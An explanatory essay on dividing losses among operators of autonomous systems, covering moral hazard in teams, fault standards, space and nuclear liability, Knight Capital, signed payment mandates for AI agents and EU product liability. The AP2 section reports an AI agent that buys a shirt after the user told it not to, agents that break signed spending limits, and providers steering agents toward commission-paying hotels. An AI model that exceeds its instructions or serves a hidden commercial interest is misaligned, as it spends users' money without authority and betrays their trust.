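Suppose four operators agree to split the cost of any collision equally, and a collision would cost £10 million. One of them could buy a safeguard, such as a second position sensor, for £400,000 a year. It would cut the annual probability of a collision by ten percentage points. The expected saving for the four together is

0.10 × £10 million = £1 million.

But the buyer pays only a quarter of any loss, so it saves £250,000. Buying the safeguard would leave it £150,000 worse off, although the four operators together would be £600,000 better off. The other three face the same calculation, so no operator buys the safeguard.

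In general, suppose a safeguard costs c and reduces the probability of a loss L by Δp. It is worth buying for the group if c < ΔpL. An operator that pays a share s of the loss will buy it only if

c < s × ΔpL.

A safeguard that costs between sΔpL and ΔpL is worth having, but the operator will not buy it. In the example, an operator would buy the safeguard only if its share of the loss exceeded 40%. Two operators splitting the loss equally would therefore buy it, but three would not.

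The waste is larger if each of the four can buy such a safeguard. Suppose the probability of a collision is 50% with no safeguards and 10% with all four.

| | Share of expected loss | Cost of safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator, if nobody buys | £1,250,000 | £0 | £1,250,000 |
| Each operator, if all four buy | £250,000 | £400,000 | £650,000 |
| An operator that refuses while the other three buy | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 |

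The four operators would each nearly halve their costs if they all bought safeguards. But whatever the others do, each operator can save £400,000 by dropping its own safeguard, which adds only £250,000 to its share of the expected loss.

Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He studied partners who divide what they jointly produce when nobody can observe how hard each has worked. Dividing a loss raises the same problem. Let xᵢ be what operator i spends on care, and p the probability of an accident. The group's total cost is lowest when each operator keeps spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly a pound:

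−(∂p/∂xᵢ) × L = 1.

An operator that pays only a share sᵢ of the loss stops sooner, when

−(∂p/∂xᵢ) × sᵢL = 1.

The two conditions match only if sᵢ = 1. But the shares of a single loss add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1. Making one operator pay the whole loss gives that operator the right incentive but leaves the others with none.

Real operators can lose customers, machines or their licence after an accident, on top of their share of the losses. In the example, an operator that expected a collision to cost it more than £1.5 million in lost business would buy the safeguard out of self-interest. Sharing losses does most harm where customers can't tell which operator was careless.

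### Restoring the incentive

The operators could share the cost of the safeguard. If each of the other three contributed £60,000, the buyer would pay £220,000 to save £250,000, and all four would gain. This works for equipment they can list and inspect, but they can't easily subsidise careful thinking this way.

They can also adopt a fault standard that requires every operator to have the safeguard and makes those without it pay for a collision. If three comply and one refuses, the one that refuses has a 20% chance of paying the full £10 million, so it risks an expected £2 million to save £400,000. Buying is still better if all the others refuse, because an operator that buys pays £400,000 and none of the loss, while one that also refuses expects to pay £1.25 million. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz, 1989) analyses the general case and shows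 that, if everyone at fault can afford to pay, a properly set fault standard produces the right level of care however they divide the damages, whereas strict liability with shared damages does not.

A court then has to decide what care was required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In the example, that means comparing £400,000 with £1 million. The ten percentage points would be hard to establish, because a court would have to estimate how much one sensor would have reduced the risk in a system of interacting machines. If the agreement names the safeguard, the court only has to find out whether the operator had it and whether it worked.

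Card companies used a standard of this kind when they made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade, and the presence of a chip is easy to check. Wagman suggests giving the loss to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If operator A could cut the risk by ten percentage points for £400,000 and operator B could do the same for £700,000, A should bear the loss.

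The proof doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose investigators can prove that a safeguard was missing in a fraction q of collisions, and that the four operators split the loss equally whenever nobody is provably at fault. If the other three comply, an operator that refuses expects to pay, in millions of pounds,

2q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 1.5q.

An operator that complies expects to pay £650,000, including its quarter of the remaining risk. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if investigators can prove fault in fewer than one collision in ten. The threshold would be higher for a more expensive or less effective safeguard.

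When nobody can observe how much care each operator takes, Holmström's solution is to let the payments add up to more than the loss. Suppose each of the four operators must pay £10 million after a collision. The safeguard now saves its buyer the full £1 million, and a court has to observe only the collision and its cost. The operators pay £40 million in total, and £10 million of that compensates the victims. The other £30 million has to go outside the group, perhaps to a public fund. If the operators got it back in equal shares, each would again pay only £2.5 million and would have no more reason to buy the safeguard than before.

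This penalty is harsh on careful operators, and it gives all four a common interest in hiding accidents. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal also pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that whoever collects the money could profit by bribing one member of the group to fail. A smaller penalty reduces these problems. In the example, any payment above £4 million each would make the safeguard worth buying.

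### The fault rule for collisions in orbit

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite is strictly liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so it pays even if it was careful. If the satellite hits another country's satellite, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. People on the ground can do nothing to avoid a falling satellite, whereas both satellite operators may have been able to prevent the collision.

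A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one satellite can have several. These states are jointly and severally liable, and can agree in advance how to divide the cost. If two countries' satellites collide and harm a third country, the first two are also jointly and severally liable to the third. They divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if they cannot establish how much each was at fault.

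The equal split divides the bill even when evidence is missing, but it can reward a state for keeping poor records. A state that was 80% at fault would pay 80% of the bill if the evidence survived and 50% if it did not. An agreement between operators could improve on this by increasing the share of any operator that failed to keep the required logs.

The Convention does not define fault. CMS's *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (2026), a law firm's note, objects that the Convention decides who pays only after damage occurs and creates no duty to prevent it. A claimant would have to show that the other side should have acted differently, even though no binding rule determines who should have moved. Right-of-way rules or a record of who claimed the duty to act would give the claimant a basis for that argument.

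In 2009 a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite. Neither government brought a claim under the Convention. Fault would have been hard to argue, since the Russian satellite could not be steered and no rule required Iridium to avoid it. The Iridium satellite had also been launched on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan, so Russia was arguably a launching state for both satellites.

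The best-known claim under the Convention concerned damage on the ground, for which liability did not depend on fault. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

The Convention makes states pay for damage, but private companies now operate most satellites. It gives those companies a reason to be careful only if their governments pass the cost on. Britain does this by requiring licensed operators to reimburse it for claims, usually up to a limit. If a country required no reimbursement, its companies would have much less reason to spend money on avoiding other people's satellites.

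### Mutual waivers and insurance pools

A failed launch can destroy property belonging to the rocket company, several satellite owners and many suppliers, all of whom could sue one another. American law requires the participants in a licensed launch to waive these claims, so each bears its own property losses and is responsible for injuries to its own employees. The partners in the International Space Station have a similar waiver, which does not cover wilful misconduct or claims by injured people.

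Waivers let each company insure its own property without also insuring against claims from the other companies. They also let a small supplier sell a valve for a rocket without risking liability for the satellite on board. Members of the public never agreed to the waiver, so American law requires the launch company to insure against their claims, up to an amount set by the FAA.

But a waiver removes the financial reason to protect the other participants. Suppose only £1 million of the £10 million loss in the earlier example is the buyer's own property. Under a waiver, the £400,000 safeguard saves the buyer only £100,000. Waivers therefore work best when everyone has a lot to lose in the same accident, as when they share a rocket. They are a poor choice for an AI agent that can overload a shared service at almost no cost to its owner.

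An insurance pool is better at paying victims. American nuclear operators each insure their own reactors, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This spreads the cost of one company's carelessness across the industry, which gives operators a strong interest in one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect and rate each other's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer has used those ratings in setting premiums.

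A pool for autonomous systems could likewise give a discount to an operator that buys the £400,000 safeguard. With premiums otherwise split equally, the buyer already saves £250,000, so a discount of slightly more than £150,000 would make the safeguard worth buying. The pool would have to check that the safeguard was still working, because an operator could collect the discount and then switch it off.

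### Cancelled trades and Knight Capital

A stock exchange can sometimes shift a loss between traders by cancelling the trade that caused it, under rules on "clearly erroneous" trades made far from the normal price. Cancelling the trade takes back the gain from whoever profited from the mistake. This is reasonable when a buyer has paid a cent for a $40 share, but it can also harm a trader who did nothing wrong.

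After the crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall. Suppose a trader bought a $100 share for $30 during the crash and immediately sold it for $60. The purchase was 70% away from the normal price, so the exchange cancelled it. The sale was only 40% away, so it stood. The trader then had to buy another share at $100 to deliver the one already sold, and lost $40 instead of making $30. Traders who fear this will hesitate to buy in a crash, when the market most needs buyers. US regulators therefore approved clearer thresholds that exchanges had to apply more consistently.

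A software failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, tested those thresholds on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. A setting that the new software used also activated an old, unused function still present on that server. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already been filled.

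While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The company ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

For an event involving that many stocks, the rules let exchanges cancel only trades priced at least 30% away from the reference price. The exchanges cancelled trades in six stocks, and Knight had to absorb the rest of the loss. It survived with $400 million from a group of investors, and a rival took it over the following year. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks.

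Knight had caused the error, had the duty to prevent it and paid for nearly all of it. This gives other firms a strong reason to test their software, and traders who had dealt with Knight in good faith could rely on their trades. But this worked because a single company's error was easy to identify and that company raised new money in time. If Knight had collapsed first, its trading partners could have borne some of the loss. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring trading firms to hold capital in proportion to the orders they can send.

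### Signed mandates for AI purchases

Purchases by AI agents usually involve smaller sums but more companies. A single sale can involve a user, an AI provider, a shop and one or more payment companies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them signed evidence of what the user authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away, such as two concert tickets for which the user will pay at most $1,000.

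1. The agent turns the request into a list of constraints, such as the event, the number of tickets and the maximum price.
2. A trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows these constraints to the user, who signs them. The signed documents are called open mandates. They name the agent's key, so another agent cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as practical.
3. The agent finds tickets, and the shop signs a statement of exactly what it is selling and at what price.
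4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this sale. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies receive a payment mandate. A digital fingerprint links both to the shop's statement.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the constraints with ordinary software and return signed receipts.

In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. According to AP2, one of its main aims is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. An earlier version of the AP2 specification lists typical disputes and the evidence for each, but calls the list "not a binding contract of any kind", because each payment network sets its own liability rules. The first three cases below come from that list, and the last is the kind Wagman describes.

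| What went wrong | What the records show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose blue shoes instead of red, and the user approved them | The user's signature on the wrong item | Little, unless the screen was misleading |
| The agent broke a signed limit while the user was away | A mismatch between the mandate and the purchase | How the AI provider and the companies that accepted the order divide the loss |
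| The shop took the money and sent nothing | A valid order and payment, but no proof of delivery | Little |
| The agent respected every limit and chose badly | Nothing irregular | Whether the user or the AI provider pays |

A fault standard suits the second case because AP2 requires the shop to check every constraint on the goods and the payment companies to check every constraint on the payment. If one of them accepts a purchase that fails a check it was responsible for, a court can see the failure in the records. A payment network could make that company pay first, then let it recover part of the money from the AI provider.

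The last case is harder. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Some of these mistakes could be checked for if the user signed a constraint on the dates, or one forbidding nonrefundable bookings without approval. But AP2 requires an exact method of evaluating each constraint, and nobody can write one for a preference such as "somewhere the children will enjoy".

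AP2 also does not yet specify how agents pass mandates to one another, so it does not cover a shopping agent that hires a specialist travel agent. It also helps only where companies require it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using shop access the user approved weeks earlier. The AI provider records the instruction, the shop records the order, and the payment service records the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. A shop that required an AP2 mandate should have refused the order because the user had never signed one.

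### Who should pay for an agent's bad judgement

Opinions differ on who should bear these losses. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. The same panel heard that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so who pays can depend on which card the agent used. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer.

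Existing law limits how far companies can shift losses. In an analysis summarised in CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says courts will probably ask whether whoever deployed an agent authorised its conduct. Contracts between a business and its AI supplier can divide losses between them, but do not bind consumers or regulators. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI itself. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha and colleagues note.

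It makes sense for the AI provider to pay when its agent breaks a recorded limit, because the provider can fix the fault for all its customers at once. If it also had to pay for every disappointing purchase within the limits, users would have little reason to explain what they want. An exception is needed where the provider earns money from shops. Wagman warns that fees or advertising could give an agent a conflict of interest that the user cannot see. If a provider steers a user towards a worse hotel that pays it commission, it should bear the loss even if the booking met every constraint.

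Blycha and colleagues say strict liability for whoever deploys an agent is an open legal question. They warn that it could discourage companies from using agents unless the companies can manage and insure the risk. Insurers can price a loss more easily when they know in advance who will owe it, so even an imperfect rule may be better than arguing over each purchase.

### Recording the terms of a deal

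Companies can settle some of these questions in the terms of sale, if they can later prove what the terms were. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published on 24 June 2026, presents an open standard for this purpose. The association, which runs private dispute proceedings, manages the standard with the technology company Integra Ledger. Founding contributors include Google, IBM and the online retailer Wayfair.

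A seller puts a file called legal-context.json at a fixed address on its website. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, requires only that the file contain a link to a downloadable document with the seller's terms. Sellers can also add stronger evidence in four levels, and Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* describes their legal effect.

| Level | What the seller or buyer adds | What it helps to prove |
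|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | That the buyer's agent could find them |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the document, attached to the transaction | Which version applied |
| 3 | The buyer's digital signature on that fingerprint | That the buyer's side expressly accepted it |
| 4 | The place and method for resolving disputes, and contacts for claims | Where and how to bring a claim |

Suppose a seller's terms on Monday promise to cover losses of up to $5,000, and on Tuesday the seller lowers the limit to $500. At level 1, a buyer who purchased on Monday might be unable to prove the higher limit. At level 2, the buyer can recalculate the fingerprint from its saved copy of the terms and show that it matches the one attached to the payment. The buyer has to save a copy because nobody can reconstruct the terms from the fingerprint.

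The Legal Context Protocol does not choose the terms or say who should pay, and the American Arbitration Association says it does not make an agreement enforceable. The protocol's *Level 1* treats an agent that goes ahead after finding the terms as having accepted them, but acknowledges that no binding authority settles whether this commits the agent's owner. Even a signature does not prove that the owner gave the agent enough authority, and consumer law can override terms that both sides accepted. In the protocol's companion paper, *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) ask who is liable when an agent acts outside its scope, but they do not give a rule.

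The American Arbitration Association earns fees from arbitration, so it benefits if more contracts send disputes to bodies like itself. The Legal Context Protocol limits this conflict of interest by letting companies choose another forum. For small purchases, formal proceedings would usually cost more than the loss. The protocol's *Level 4* suggests checking delivery before payment for cheap, frequent deals and holding the money in escrow for expensive ones. Both measures prevent some losses, so operators don't have to divide them.

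A group of operators could use the protocol to record their loss-sharing agreement. Each transaction would then carry proof of which version applied, which matters if the members change the shares every year. The agreement would not bind an injured bystander or a company that never accepted the terms.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive will give injured people a clearer route to compensation. According to the European Parliament, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The final text from the Council of the EU counts software as a product, whether it is installed or used online, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free open-source software supplied non-commercially.

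Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Several provisions make this easier with complicated software. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

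In judging whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A drone maker therefore can't rely only on tests of its drone in isolation if it could have foreseen that the drone would swerve into another company's. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is also responsible for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

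Companies responsible for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how they then divide the cost. A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim because someone else's act also contributed to the damage or because a contract limits its liability. However, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree not to recover any of the cost from that firm. Such agreements protect small firms from ruinous claims but give them less reason to be careful.

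Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work. If a delivery drone injures a pedestrian and damages a warehouse, the pedestrian can claim but the warehouse company cannot. Financial loss alone does not qualify, so the failed family holiday falls outside the directive. Liability falls on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. An operator that simply buys and flies a drone is not liable under the directive, but one that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

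Other claims depend on contracts and on each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that European lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

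### One accident under four rules

Suppose companies A, B and C cause a drone accident. A's drone enters the wrong corridor because A skipped a software update. B's drone should hold its course but turns, and the two collide. C, which runs the shared service, delivers the warning late. The wreckage causes £9 million in injuries and damage to homes, and £1 million in damage to a depot owned by company D, which did nothing wrong.

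Investigators put A's share of the fault at 50%, B's at 30% and C's at 20%. A is a small company that can pay only £2.5 million, all of it from insurance. The table shows the final cost to each party in millions of pounds, excluding legal fees. Where A can't pay its share, B and C divide the shortfall in proportion to their own fault.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
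| Equal shares through a pool | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Proportional shares by fault | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Joint and several liability, then division by fault | 2.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual waiver between operators, with joint and several liability to outsiders | 2.50 | 3.90 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0 |

The pool pays the victims in full but charges D as much as A. Proportional shares charge B and C most accurately, but leave the victims £2.25 million short because A runs out of money. Joint and several liability protects everyone who was not at fault. Under this rule, B pays £1.5 million more than its share. That is hard on B, but B could have refused to share the airspace with an underinsured company, and the victims had no such choice.

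A never pays more than its insurance, so its cost is the same under every rule and changing the division of losses can't make it more careful. The operators should require members to carry enough insurance for their largest plausible share, which here means at least £5 million for A. With that cover, under both proportional shares and joint and several liability, A would bear £5 million, B £3 million, and C £2 million, while D and the people outside would bear none of the losses.

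The insurance moves the £5 million from A to its insurer, so A's reason to take care depends on the terms of the policy. An insurer that charges every drone company the same premium gives A no reason to install updates promptly. One that makes A pay the first £500,000 of any claim, and raises A's premium after a missed update, gives A a reason to act before an accident.
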